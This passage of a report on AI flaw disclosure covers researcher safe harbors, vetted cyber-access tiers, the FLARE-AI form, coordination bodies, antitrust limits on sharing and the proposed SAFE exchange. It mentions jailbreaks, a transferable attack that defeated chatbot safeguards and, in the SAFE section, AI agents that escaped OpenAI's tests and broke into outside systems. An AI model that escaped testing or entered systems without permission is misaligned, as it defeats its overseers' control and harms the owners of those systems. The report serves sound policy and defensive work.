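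HackerOne's wording goes beyond the 2024 model text by promising not to report a researcher. Prosecutors often learn of a computer crime from the company concerned, so this promise could protect researchers. The statement does not mention that US law requires online services to report sexual images of children that they learn of, whatever they have promised a researcher. The wording is also weaker than the 2024 text on threats, which that text ruled out along with lawsuits. A company whose lawyers sent a researcher an intimidating letter might still be keeping to HackerOne's wording.

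The statement defines good faith broadly enough to include the medicine tester. It covers testing for "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome," so she would not have to show that her finding concerns security. She would have to avoid harm and use the results mainly to make that AI system, or the people who use it, safer. The Justice Department's definition refers to a whole class of products instead, so someone who studies one company's chatbot mostly to learn how chatbots in general behave might fit it better than HackerOne's on this point. The statement's examples of bad faith are withholding findings until the company pays, doing unnecessary damage or taking sensitive data, and copying a system to build a competitor.

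The restriction to a company's own systems matters because many AI products run on another company's model. Suppose a hospital adopts the statement for a patient chatbot built on an OpenAI model. The hospital can authorize tests of its own instructions, filters and records, but it cannot authorize anyone to jailbreak the model itself. OpenAI could treat a tester's prompts as a breach of its usage policy and might penalize the hospital's account, because the prompts would come through it.

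The statement does not specify who judges good faith, and it does not mention accounts or publication. In the accompanying guide, HackerOne advises companies not to decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. It recommends that the two sides try to agree and, if they can't, look to established best practices. It also advises against withdrawing protection retroactively. HackerOne left the advice on good faith out of the text companies adopt, which is a weakness.

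### Who has adopted the statement

HackerOne turns on its older Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which covers traditional security research, by default in every new program, but the AI statement is optional. A company that adopts the AI statement gets a badge on its program page and can turn the statement off only through HackerOne's staff. Adopting it does not change which systems the program covers.

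HackerOne (2026) named no adopters when it announced the statement, although Anthropic was on its list of customers. In the record of Anthropic's bounty policy on 7 May 2026, the field for the AI safe harbor is empty. Anthropic had probably not adopted the statement, but an empty field is weaker evidence than a "no." The field for the Gold Standard is also empty, although Anthropic's older disclosure program, which stopped taking reports the same day, is recorded as protected by that standard. The bounty rules contain only Anthropic's own safe harbor, under which the company alone decides whether a tester acted in good faith.

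OpenAI runs its bounty on Bugcrowd, a competing platform, so it cannot display HackerOne's badge there, though it could copy the wording. When the statement came out, Johnson noted that both developers had generally kept tighter control of outside security research. Neither responded to his request for comment. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network and decides which ones to use, sometimes for as little as five to ten hours a year.

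### Vetted access is a different kind of protection

OpenAI and Anthropic have built programs that verify security professionals' identities and relax some safeguards for them. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is now called Daybreak. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company introduced two access tiers in August. Daybreak Blue is the broader tier, while Daybreak Red includes a model specialized for cybersecurity and needs separate approval. OpenAI intends the program for authorized defensive work, and its usage policies still apply to everyone in it.

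Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers on 6 October 2026. The program admits individuals only to the lowest tier, Defense Access, which covers tasks such as analyzing malware and confirming that a suspected vulnerability is real. Individual applicants must show a government photo ID and describe their planned work, and they may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. It retains participants' data to watch for misuse, although some organizations are exempt.

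Red Team Access, the middle tier, covers authorized break-ins to test a system's defenses. Anthropic offers it only to organizations, for up to 75 people each. A testing firm can qualify with, for example, a recent credit for a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without that kind of proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognized certificates, and evidence of recent client work. The top tier is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

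Both programs help people use a model to examine other software, but neither authorizes attacks on the model itself. Someone with Defense Access who jailbreaks Claude to study its behavior is still subject to the rule against getting around its guardrails, because the usage policy "still applies in full." Anthropic also does not promise not to sue participants.

Under the 2024 legal safe harbor, researchers would be judged afterwards on their conduct, whereas a vetted program gives named people advance permission, which the company can withdraw. Anthropic may narrow or end access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

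Advance checks are as reasonable for help with cyberattacks as for weapons research. They also let honest researchers do work that filters would otherwise block, which a promise not to sue cannot do. Anthropic expressly includes independent bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure among the permitted uses of Defense Access. A researcher who wants Claude's help finding faults in a television or a web browser may therefore gain more from that program than from any safe harbor. The medicine tester would gain nothing, because she is not doing security work and no cyber filter blocks her.

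### The August 2026 lockout

In August 2026 OpenAI removed some individual researchers' access to Daybreak Blue. The company explained on a help page that it had corrected a technical problem in its verification process. "This was our error," it wrote, and it apologized. It emailed people who needed to verify again, but it would judge them under its current requirements and did not guarantee that they would regain access.

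OpenAI did not say how many people it had removed or what had gone wrong. It may have approved people who never qualified and removed them when it fixed the problem, or it may have mishandled the records of people who did qualify. The requirement to apply again under current rules fits the first explanation somewhat better but doesn't rule out the second.

Two people described losing access in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's user forum. One had held approval for more than a month, lost it, verified again as OpenAI asked, and was found ineligible. OpenAI's support staff reportedly said they could not restore the earlier result. The other, who had been using the model through the Codex coding agent, lost access on 19 August. Nobody has independently verified either account, but the first is consistent with OpenAI's help page, which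 states that users cannot retry or appeal verification and that support staff cannot override a result or explain it in more detail.

The appeals process in the 2024 proposal would have let these researchers contest the decision. Anthropic offers a partial remedy by letting rejected applicants apply again after seven days. OpenAI's researchers faced milder consequences than a ban, since OpenAI says people who lose this access keep their ChatGPT accounts and existing conversations. But a person halfway through analyzing a vulnerability would have lost the tool the work depended on.

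### Attempts to make protection a norm or a law

Companies can change their voluntary promises at any time, and several bodies have sought firmer protections. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), written by a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened, supported safe harbors for good-faith outside evaluation, modeled on existing protections for security researchers. Rishi Bommasani helped write both the report and the 2024 proposal, so the report's endorsement is not entirely independent. California's frontier AI law, passed in September 2025, protects employees who report serious dangers but gives outside researchers no safe harbor.

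*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) covers a related but different practice, in which outside auditors check developers' safety claims using secure access to non-public information. Because these auditors need the company's cooperation, companies could accept regular audits and still ban uninvited tests. An auditor's access would not help independent testers, such as a pharmacist who tests chatbots in her spare time.

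The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to combining the two safe harbors. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Companies that sign agree to give a suitable number of independent external evaluators free access to these models after release, and to publish criteria for choosing them. They also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the models or publishing the results. Technical retaliation seems to include closing an evaluator's account.

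To be protected, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the model's availability, misuse confidential user data, create a serious risk to public safety, or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which may delay publication for no more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. The company can take longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would increase the risk. The 30-business-day limit is firmer than OpenAI's target or Anthropic's open-ended request.

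OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and Meta refused. The code's main weakness for independent testers is that its promise covers only evaluators a company has given access under its own criteria, so the company still chooses whom to protect. The code also mostly covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and large-scale manipulation. The medicine tester could apply to a signatory, but a chatbot that talks some patients out of their treatment in one language would probably not count as a systemic risk. If the company turned her down, the code would not stop it from closing her account.

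## What a standardized AI flaw report asks for

Companies' promises mostly cover only testers who report what they find, and a developer needs enough detail to reproduce a flaw before it can fix it. In March 2025, 34 authors from 24 organizations, including Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and several universities, called for a standard report that testers could send to any AI company. They also wanted companies to publish rules of engagement, which tell testers how to behave, and to pay bounties for a wider range of flaws.

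### The 2025 proposal

Longpre and Appel wrote in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that testers are often unsure what to report, when, and to whom. The proposed form asks them to identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policies it violates, and add tags that help the developer rank it. Some entries are optional, and software fills in others when the tester submits the form. If the flaw lies in a model's answers, the tester should also state how often the bad answer appears in response to relevant prompts.

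The proposal built on the earlier one by Cattell and colleagues, who wanted testers to compare a model's measured behavior with a published statement of its intent and scope. DEF CON, a hackers' conference, hosted a trial of that procedure in 2024. Participants received documents stating the intent and scope, prepared reports with statistics, and took disputes to an independent panel. Longpre and colleagues conclude in the FLARE-AI paper that the trial showed the procedure was feasible. But the organizers supplied the documents and the panel, which are usually unavailable to someone testing a commercial chatbot.

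Companies would write their own rules of engagement. Longpre and Appel want a company to refrain from legal action if there is no evidence that the tester broke those rules. This would protect testers more than the 2024 safe harbor proposal, which required researchers to be ready to justify their conduct in court. But a company can also write rules that ordinary AI testing breaks. Anthropic's rule against keeping collected data is an example, if taken literally.

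Longpre and Appel also object that many companies offer testers only an email address. They prefer a reporting page where a tester can stay anonymous and still answer questions while the developer reproduces and fixes the flaw. HackerOne, Bugcrowd and the AI testing group Humane Intelligence already provide such pages.

A flaw bounty is a bug bounty that covers safety and trustworthiness as well as security. The few precedents include Twitter's bounty for finding bias in its image-cropping algorithm. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets compare flaw bounties to software companies' disclosure programs and urge AI companies to adopt a similar "default to disclosure." HackerOne sells such programs and would profit if AI companies adopted them. OpenAI's public safety bounty is a partial step toward such a program.

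### Twelve existing systems

The FLARE-AI paper, presented by Longpre and colleagues at a machine learning conference in 2026, compares 12 prominent systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four belong to AI developers: two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google. Three come from security bodies: CERT/CC, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the nonprofit MITRE, whose ATLAS project collects attacks on AI systems. Mozilla's 0DIN is a bounty program for AI. Three are public databases: the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), the AI Incident Database (AIID) and AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents and controversies. The last is a framework from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. It has no public form yet, but some governments use it internally.

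| Reporting system | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Route to publication | Sharing or coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, AI bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, content reports | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
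| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No | No | Yes |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | No | Yes | No |
| Mozilla 0DIN | 9 | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AIID | 7 | 19 | Yes | Yes | No |
| AIAAIC | 9 | 10 | No | Yes | No |
| OECD | 7 | 29 | No | Yes | Yes |

Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports. Nine provide a route to publication, and eight have a process for sharing reports or coordinating with others. The last two counts cover stated arrangements, which may not be followed in practice. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors.

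The forms range from 7 fields to 53, but length is a poor guide to how much a recipient learns. Longpre and colleagues also counted the kinds of information that each form explicitly requests. OpenAI's seven-field form on Bugcrowd covers 11 kinds, while the AI Incident Database's 19-field form covers only 9. The OECD framework has just over half as many fields as MITRE's form but covers more kinds.

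Even the longer forms often omit information developers need. People can use Claude through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product, and can choose among several models, versions and modes. To find the cause of a problem, the developer needs to know which combination the person used, and the location may affect which laws apply. Most of the forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. Recipients also want to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, because that affects how fast they must act, but only CERT/CC and Google ask about this.

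A researcher who finds a flaw affecting several companies must fill in several of these forms, each with different questions and categories. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

Most of the comparison dates from the second half of 2025, and companies change their forms. Anthropic closed its older disclosure program on HackerOne in May 2026, so the first row of the table may no longer describe a working form.

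### The FLARE-AI form, step by step

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to connect these systems rather than replace them. Reporters work through eight steps on a website, starting with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm, for example to people, rights, property or infrastructure?
2. Could someone with bad intent use the flaw?
3. Does the report involve real or synthetic sexual images of children?

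The software uses the first two answers to classify the report as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard, so the reporter does not need to know these terms. For example, a flaw that has hurt nobody and is of no use to an attacker is a hazard.

If the reporter answers yes to the third question, FLARE-AI does not accept the report and directs them to the appropriate authorities. Child safety organizations had warned that a reporting tool could end up distributing illegal images. They recommended sending the evidence to a body such as the Internet Watch Foundation and a version of the report without the images or prompts to FLARE-AI. Blocking the report altogether is safer for the reporter and the project, but the developer of a faulty image generator does not hear about the problem through this channel.

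Other reporters then enter their contact details and the affected system. The paper lists six required entries: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. The identifier need not be a name, since Longpre and colleagues made contact details optional after the consultation and describe converting identifiers into irreversible codes.

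The remaining questions depend on earlier answers, so the form has between 17 and 30 fields. Questions about attackers appear only if the reporter thinks someone could misuse the flaw. Choosing "psychological" harm opens a list of narrower categories, such as harassment. After the reporter names a product, the website shows links to the company policies that may apply. Reporters can also add steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics, files, the people affected, and their plans for publication.

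Longpre and colleagues borrowed the harm categories from AIAAIC and based the flaw categories on lists by OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks common software security weaknesses. Many of the menus have a text box for problems that don't fit.

At the end, the reporter can download the report as JSON, a plain-text format that labels every entry so software can read it. A second version, JSON-LD, links those labels to published definitions, so that software can match records of the same system in different databases. A developer's software can then sort the reports and send each one to the right team. FLARE-AI can also convert a report into the formats that CERT/CC and other recipients use and, if the reporter agrees, send it to them.

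Labels only help if people choose them correctly, and the paper's sample report shows how this can go wrong. It describes an attack that recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through carefully chosen queries. But it labels the affected system as GPT-3.5-Turbo, which the description never mentions. It also classifies the attack as having caused real-world harm, although the people who carried it out were testing the system. A program that sorted reports by label would miss both problems, though an engineer who read the description would notice them.

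### Short forms and detailed reports

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. Nine worked for AI developers, and others came from security bodies, incident databases, bounty platforms and child safety groups. The largest group was 14 academics, 12 of them from the authors' own universities, so some of the advice probably came from people who already liked the idea. Most of the organizations were North American or European.

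Security researchers, who file reports, warned that too many required fields would put people off. Developers, who receive the reports, asked for details that are each reasonable but together make the form long. They wanted to know the reporter's country, partly because of their duties under the EU's Digital Services Act, and whether the problem had occurred in the API, in a testing environment or in another firm's product. They also wanted session identifiers, codes that let them find the conversation in their own records.

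FLARE-AI requires only the six basic entries and highlights the most useful optional ones. This mostly favors reporters. The 2025 proposal required reports to explain how to reproduce the flaw and which policies it violated. FLARE-AI makes both optional, so someone can submit a report that the developer has no way to check. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that recipients may need to ask follow-up questions, but a developer cannot do so if the reporter left no address. The reporting pages that Longpre and Appel recommended in 2025 would avoid this problem by letting anonymous testers stay in touch.

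Asking for detail may also help recipients by discouraging careless reports, since detail takes effort to provide. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence PBC, told Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, that flaw-reporting schemes must cope with a flood of reports, many of which may not be serious. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, which relays reporting by the *Financial Times*, describes such a flood at Apple. AI-generated reports of nonexistent vulnerabilities were clogging Apple's reviews, so the company capped the number each researcher could submit and imposed a 30-day waiting period. An Italian startup, Bynario, then found a serious flaw in macOS but could not report it because it had reached its limit. Apple has since contacted the firm.

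Longer forms would probably not have spared Apple, because an AI system can fill in 30 fields as easily as six. The extra fields mostly burden people who type the answers themselves. A better filter is evidence that the recipient can check quickly, such as a session identifier that leads to a real conversation. This favors asking for a few entries that are hard to fake, but both the short and long versions of FLARE-AI leave those optional.

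Outsiders also cannot know some of the details that recipients want. The form has a section on the factors responsible for a flaw, but academics pointed out that a reporter usually cannot tell whether training data, user feedback or hidden instructions produced a bad answer. To address legal risk, Longpre and colleagues also changed the heading "policy violations," which seemed to invite the reporter to admit wrongdoing, to "potential policy violations."

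### The medicine advice on the form

Suppose the medicine tester reports all three chatbots at once. She found the dangerous advice in 18 of 200 long conversations with the first chatbot, four of 50 with the second, and two of 50 with the third. She did not find it in another 100 held in English.

| Entry | Her answer | Why it is easy or hard |
|---|---|---|
| Harm already caused? | No | She cannot see what happened to real patients |
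| Useful to someone with bad intent? | No | A seller of fake remedies might want the same advice |
| Sexual images of children? | No | Easy |
| System and version | Three product names, version unknown | A company can change its model without telling users |
| Type of flaw | False information | The categories come from security lists, and this is the nearest fit |
| Impact | Physical harm | Easy |
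| Description | What the chatbots advised, and in which language | The language has no entry of its own |
| Steps to reproduce | Her invented patient's history and questions | Long conversations diverge, so the same opening can end differently |
| How often | 18 in 200 for the first chatbot | Expensive to establish |
| Session identifiers | Those of the conversations with bad advice | They may reveal her account |
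| Potential policy violation | An unwritten rule against talking patients out of treatment | Usage policies mostly govern users, not the chatbot |
| Responsible factors | Unknown | Only the developers can investigate |
| Severity for individuals and for society | High for a patient, unknown for society | Only the developers know how many people have such conversations |
| Plans to publish | Yes, within 30 days | A company may ask her to wait longer |

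A tester who finds that a chatbot sometimes gives bad medical advice in a particular language could fill in only the required entries and submit the report in a few minutes. The developer would learn of the flaw but could easily dismiss the report. The optional entries make the report persuasive, and several of them are the hardest to fill in.

The first question is hard to answer because it allows only yes or no. Longpre and colleagues added an "unknown" option for details such as the model, but not for the opening questions. If the tester answers no, software may file her report as a hazard, alongside problems that have never affected anyone. A developer could search its records for real patients who received the advice, but it has less reason to do so if the report is marked as a hazard. The question is also narrower than the paper's definition of an incident, which includes policy violations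 that harm nobody.

She found the flaw in 18 of 200 conversations with the first chatbot, or 9%, with a plausible range of about 6% to 14% by the usual calculation. The second chatbot's rate is 8% and the third's is 4%, but with only 50 conversations each, their ranges are roughly 3% to 19% and 1% to 13%, so she cannot tell the developers which of the two is worse. Her 100 English conversations without the flaw are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so she cannot report that it occurs "only in this language."

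All these figures also describe a patient she invented, and a real one might ask about other medicines or get frustrated after ten messages. She also has to decide what counts as dangerous advice, since "ask whether you still need this" is different from "you can stop taking it." Her count would be more convincing if a second person read the transcripts, but that person would have to know the language, as would the staff at the three companies who check her work.

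Without a script, her 400 conversations would take 200 hours at half an hour each. Someone who has done that much work will hardly care whether the form has six fields or thirty, but the difference matters much more to a patient who receives the advice once, is alarmed by it and has ten minutes to report it.

Session identifiers would save developers the most time, because developers could use them to find the conversations in their own records and see which version of the model had answered. But those records normally also show whose account was used. Even if the medicine tester left her name off the form, the identifiers could reveal her to a company that bans unsolicited safety testing. She would have to choose between staying anonymous and giving the developer the best evidence, unless the company had first promised not to close her account.

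### What remains untested

Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026 as a working demonstration. Anyone can fill in the form and download the result, but the website delivers reports to only a few organizations that have agreed to receive them. According to Carnegie Mellon University, FLARE-AI connects to CERT/CC's case-handling system, among other channels. The launch announcement invites readers to submit a "first test report" and contains no usage figures. An earlier prototype had been on the model-sharing site Hugging Face since August 2025. In June 2026, before the public launch, Hugging Face listed it as "sleeping," its label for programs that have shut down, usually for lack of visitors.

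Security researchers tested prototypes of the form by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. They identified confusing terms, missing "unknown" options and uploaded files that lacked any explanation, and Longpre and colleagues fixed these problems. The tests are good evidence that the form is easier to use than its first drafts, but not of whether more people will report flaws, because every participant had already found a flaw and agreed to report it. Longpre and colleagues leave reporting rates, triage speed and the quality of coordination to future research.

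The project could test the form's length by giving some visitors the six-field version and others a longer one, then counting how many finish and how many of their reports a developer can reproduce. If the short form brought in many more reports but few that anyone could reproduce, recipients would be right to ask for more information. The form's usefulness also depends on developers reading the reports, which the consultation could not test either.

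The International Organization for Standardization is also drafting a standard for reporting AI incidents. In June 2026, three members of the US House introduced the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, and Knight reports that members of the FLARE-AI group advised on it. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes the bill as creating a voluntary program at the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with common definitions, reporting frameworks and a national database. The office of Rep. Deborah Ross, one of the sponsors, describes the program more narrowly, as a way for AI developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models. If the narrower description is right, the medicine tester could not use the program herself, and her finding would enter the database only if one of the three developers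 chose to submit it.

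## How a report reaches every affected company and becomes public

The medicine tester found the same dangerous advice in three developers' chatbots, and others that she has not tried may give it too. Longpre and Appel call such flaws transferable, and write that similar systems often share the same kinds of flaw. Attacks can also transfer. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers used freely downloadable models to work out strings of odd-looking text, which then defeated the safeguards of several commercial chatbots. Every developer whose system has the flaw could use the report, but often only one receives it.

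### Why a report stays with one developer

Because developers seldom pass reports to competitors, a person who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models has to contact each company. Many of the researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to had not heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and even fewer knew of bodies such as CERT/CC. Developers often list two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem. Some researchers post their jailbreaks on social media instead. Others report to only one company, which can leave the flaw in place everywhere else.

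The company that gets the report has little reason to forward it. Its staff would spend time on a competitor's product, and it would have to admit that its own chatbot had failed.

The same companies cooperate more readily over ordinary software. In June 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others joined Akrites, a Linux Foundation (2026) project in which they share one response team to fix and disclose vulnerabilities in critical open-source software. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* also covers vulnerabilities in other vendors' code. OpenAI prefers to contact the vendor privately, but in some circumstances it may inform suitable third parties without the vendor's consent. The members of Akrites depend on much of the same open-source code, so a repair helps them all without embarrassing any one of them. By contrast, a chatbot that gives patients bad advice is one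 company's product, and its competitors may gain customers if the problem becomes known.

The largest developers can talk to each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has organized some information sharing among its members. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to it. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, no startup or smaller company is a member, and neither is SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. If a small firm made one of the three chatbots, it would be left out of any discussion there.

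### Whether antitrust law stops rivals from sharing

Companies also give a legal reason for keeping findings to themselves. Agreements between competitors can draw antitrust scrutiny, and Lawfare argues that perceived legal risk alone can deter a cautious company. Just Security describes a researcher who notices a risk that also affects a competitor's model and wants to contact a counterpart there. The company's lawyers cannot give general permission because the answer depends on the facts of each exchange, and the researcher, if busy, may drop the idea. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which had offered some reassurance. A company can still ask the Justice Department for its view in advance, but the reply often takes months.

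There is some evidence that antitrust concerns make companies hold back from sharing information. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, testified that its members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, in which one developer trains a model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. The International Center for Law & Economics relays another example, a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only released models. Antitrust concerns may explain that limit, but so might reluctance to show a competitor an unfinished product. A company that doesn't want to share can also use the law as an excuse. The Just Security article acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries play a part. It also argues for new legislation, and was written by people whose institute advised the sponsors.

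The medicine report seems unlikely to cause antitrust trouble. It contains nothing about prices, customers or business plans, and a developer that forwarded it would only be warning a competitor of a danger to patients. The risk would grow if the three developers then agreed on a common response, such as blocking all medical answers in that language or delaying new models until they had solved the problem. A court could treat an agreement to delay as a restriction of output, which can be illegal regardless of its benefits. Each developer can avoid this risk by choosing its own fix. The developers also don't need to talk to one another if the tester or a neutral coordinator sends the report to all three, so antitrust law is one reason to have a coordinator.

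On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It follows a 2015 law under which companies that share certain cybersecurity information do not violate antitrust law. Senator Schiff's office says in its *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) that no equivalent protection exists for sharing information about AI threats. Under the bill, a company could defend itself against an antitrust claim by proving that it acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk. The list covers theft or weaponization of models by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran; help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks; serious risks to critical infrastructure; and loss of human oversight. It also includes self-improving AI and unauthorized access that could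 lead to these dangers.

Dangerous medical advice is not on the list. If the bill passed, a developer could more safely warn its competitors about a jailbreak that yields instructions for a biological weapon, but would get no new protection for forwarding the medicine report. A cautious lawyer might even conclude from the omission that sharing such reports is legally risky, much as Perlmutter feared that a narrow copyright exemption would make other research look illegal.

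There are good reasons to keep the list short. ProMarket warns that a coalition formed to defend against AI threats could become a front for an illegal cartel, and recommends that companies first get the Justice Department's view of their plans. That process may suit a standing arrangement for exchanging reports, which the companies could submit once, but it is too slow for an urgent finding.

### A new coordination center

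In 2025, Longpre and Appel proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive flaw reports and pass them to everyone who could help, including developers, suppliers of training data, services that host or distribute models, app makers, government agencies and, after a delay, the public. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the delay and handle companies' requests for more time.

The medicine tester would send the center one report about the three chatbots. The center's staff would contact the three developers and then look for other companies that had built health apps on the same models. Those companies are hard to find because, as Longpre and Appel point out, companies often put models into their products without the public knowing. The developers know who their business customers are, so the center would depend on them to pass on the warning or provide a list of those customers.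 The staff could also ask a fourth developer to run the tester's conversations on its own chatbot, which the tester would otherwise have to do herself.

The center would decide who hears of a flaw and when it becomes public. In their announcement, Longpre and Appel do not identify who would pay for it. Developers have the money and would benefit from the reports, but a center that depended on their contributions would find it awkward to publish over their objections. Government funding would avoid that conflict but create political ones. In the FLARE-AI paper, Longpre and colleagues write that a central body needs governance that parties with competing interests can trust, but they do not settle what form it should take.

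The announcement also leaves open what the center would do if a company ignored a report. If the first chatbot's developer never replied, the center could publish a warning to patients when the delay ran out, but as a voluntary body it could not make the company change the model. Its warning would probably attract more attention than one from a pharmacist working alone.

### CERT/CC as the coordinator

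CERT/CC already does this kind of work for software, with an established staff and procedures, and it has begun to include AI vulnerabilities.

CERT/CC would probably decline the medicine tester's case, because its definition of a vulnerability requires a security policy that someone could breach. If it accepted, it would contact the three developers and follow its usual software procedure, normally publishing after 45 days even if one of them never answered. CERT/CC's procedure is clearer than the proposed center's about what happens if a company doesn't respond.

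CERT/CC is part of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which the US Defense Department sponsors. The federal government pays for much of its work, which keeps it independent of the AI companies but exposes it to budget decisions in Washington. To handle behavioral flaws, it would have to widen its definition of a vulnerability and find people who can judge, for example, whether a chatbot is giving dangerous advice about blood pressure pills in a language few CERT/CC analysts speak. Incident databases such as the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC would accept the medicine report more readily, but they publish reports and do not negotiate fixes with companies.

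CISA and MITRE also coordinate among organizations, but CISA's form covers only security incidents, and neither body offers the tester a route to publication.

### Software that sends one report to many recipients

FLARE-AI does part of a coordinator's job without coordinating staff. When the medicine tester finishes the form, the software adds the developers of the products she named to a suggested list of recipients, along with relevant agencies, databases and coordinators. She chooses from the list, and the software sends the report to each recipient's official email address or through a direct connection to its system. Longpre and colleagues describe dozens of possible recipients, though only a few had signed up at launch.

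The tester decides who receives her report, and no one checks it first, so any overstatement reaches all three developers. Running the website should cost little, since by default it stores nothing and has no staff handling cases. The main burden is the time recipients spend reading reports, which could become considerable if one click sends a worthless report to a dozen of them.

The tester has to keep track of the three companies herself, send reminders to any that ignore her, and decide when to publish. A developer whose chatbot she never tested would learn of the flaw only if she chose to notify it too, or through a coordinator or database.

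FLARE-AI could work with a coordinator, since it can also send reports to CERT/CC. The tester could notify the three developers directly and ask a coordinator to step in only if one of them stopped responding. This arrangement makes sense for security vulnerabilities, but for behavioral flaws it needs a coordinator willing to accept them. There is therefore still a case for the 2025 proposal, perhaps as a small office that handles neglected reports.

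### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

In August 2026, a group of technology companies proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), whose members would mainly report their own failures. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced a draft of the exchange. The companies belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA had launched a week earlier, after AI agents escaped from OpenAI's tests and broke into outside systems. SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, notify the affected organizations, look for recurring failures, and publish guidance and reusable tests.

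Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out what members would have to report. The list includes cases in which an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Some near misses also count. A member could not excuse itself by explaining that its agent had believed it was in a simulation, because "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." Each incident would start several clocks:

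- The member notifies affected organizations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible data exposure, according to Cybersecurity Dive.
- It sends SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- It publishes a preliminary factual report within 30 days, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints.
- It provides an update on repairs within 90 days.

These deadlines apply to members and the incidents they are involved in. The proposed membership includes independent security researchers, according to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026), so an outsider might join and help analyze what others report. But neither the Linux Foundation nor NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes a way for a non-member to report a flaw in another company's system. The medicine tester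 could not count on using the proposed process, and her finding would be outside its subject anyway, because no AI agent broke into anything and no confidential information leaked.

SAFE would offer companies no formal legal protection for what they disclose. A member that reported an incident within four days would create a written account that an injured party might later demand in court. The alliance expects the security industry's habit of sharing threat information to overcome this worry, and an NVIDIA executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback." The organizers model SAFE on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, but pilots have a stronger incentive to report, because US aviation regulators generally waive the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. SAFE has no regulator that could make such an offer. The Linux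 Foundation says SAFE would respect existing contracts, so joining would not release a tester from a chatbot's terms of service.

The alliance had more than 120 member organizations when it published the draft, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were still outside when the alliance moved under the Linux Foundation's governance on 2 September, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. If they stay out, reports of their agents' failures will reach SAFE mostly from the organizations those agents have attacked. SAFE was still a draft open for comment in early September.

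### Security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws

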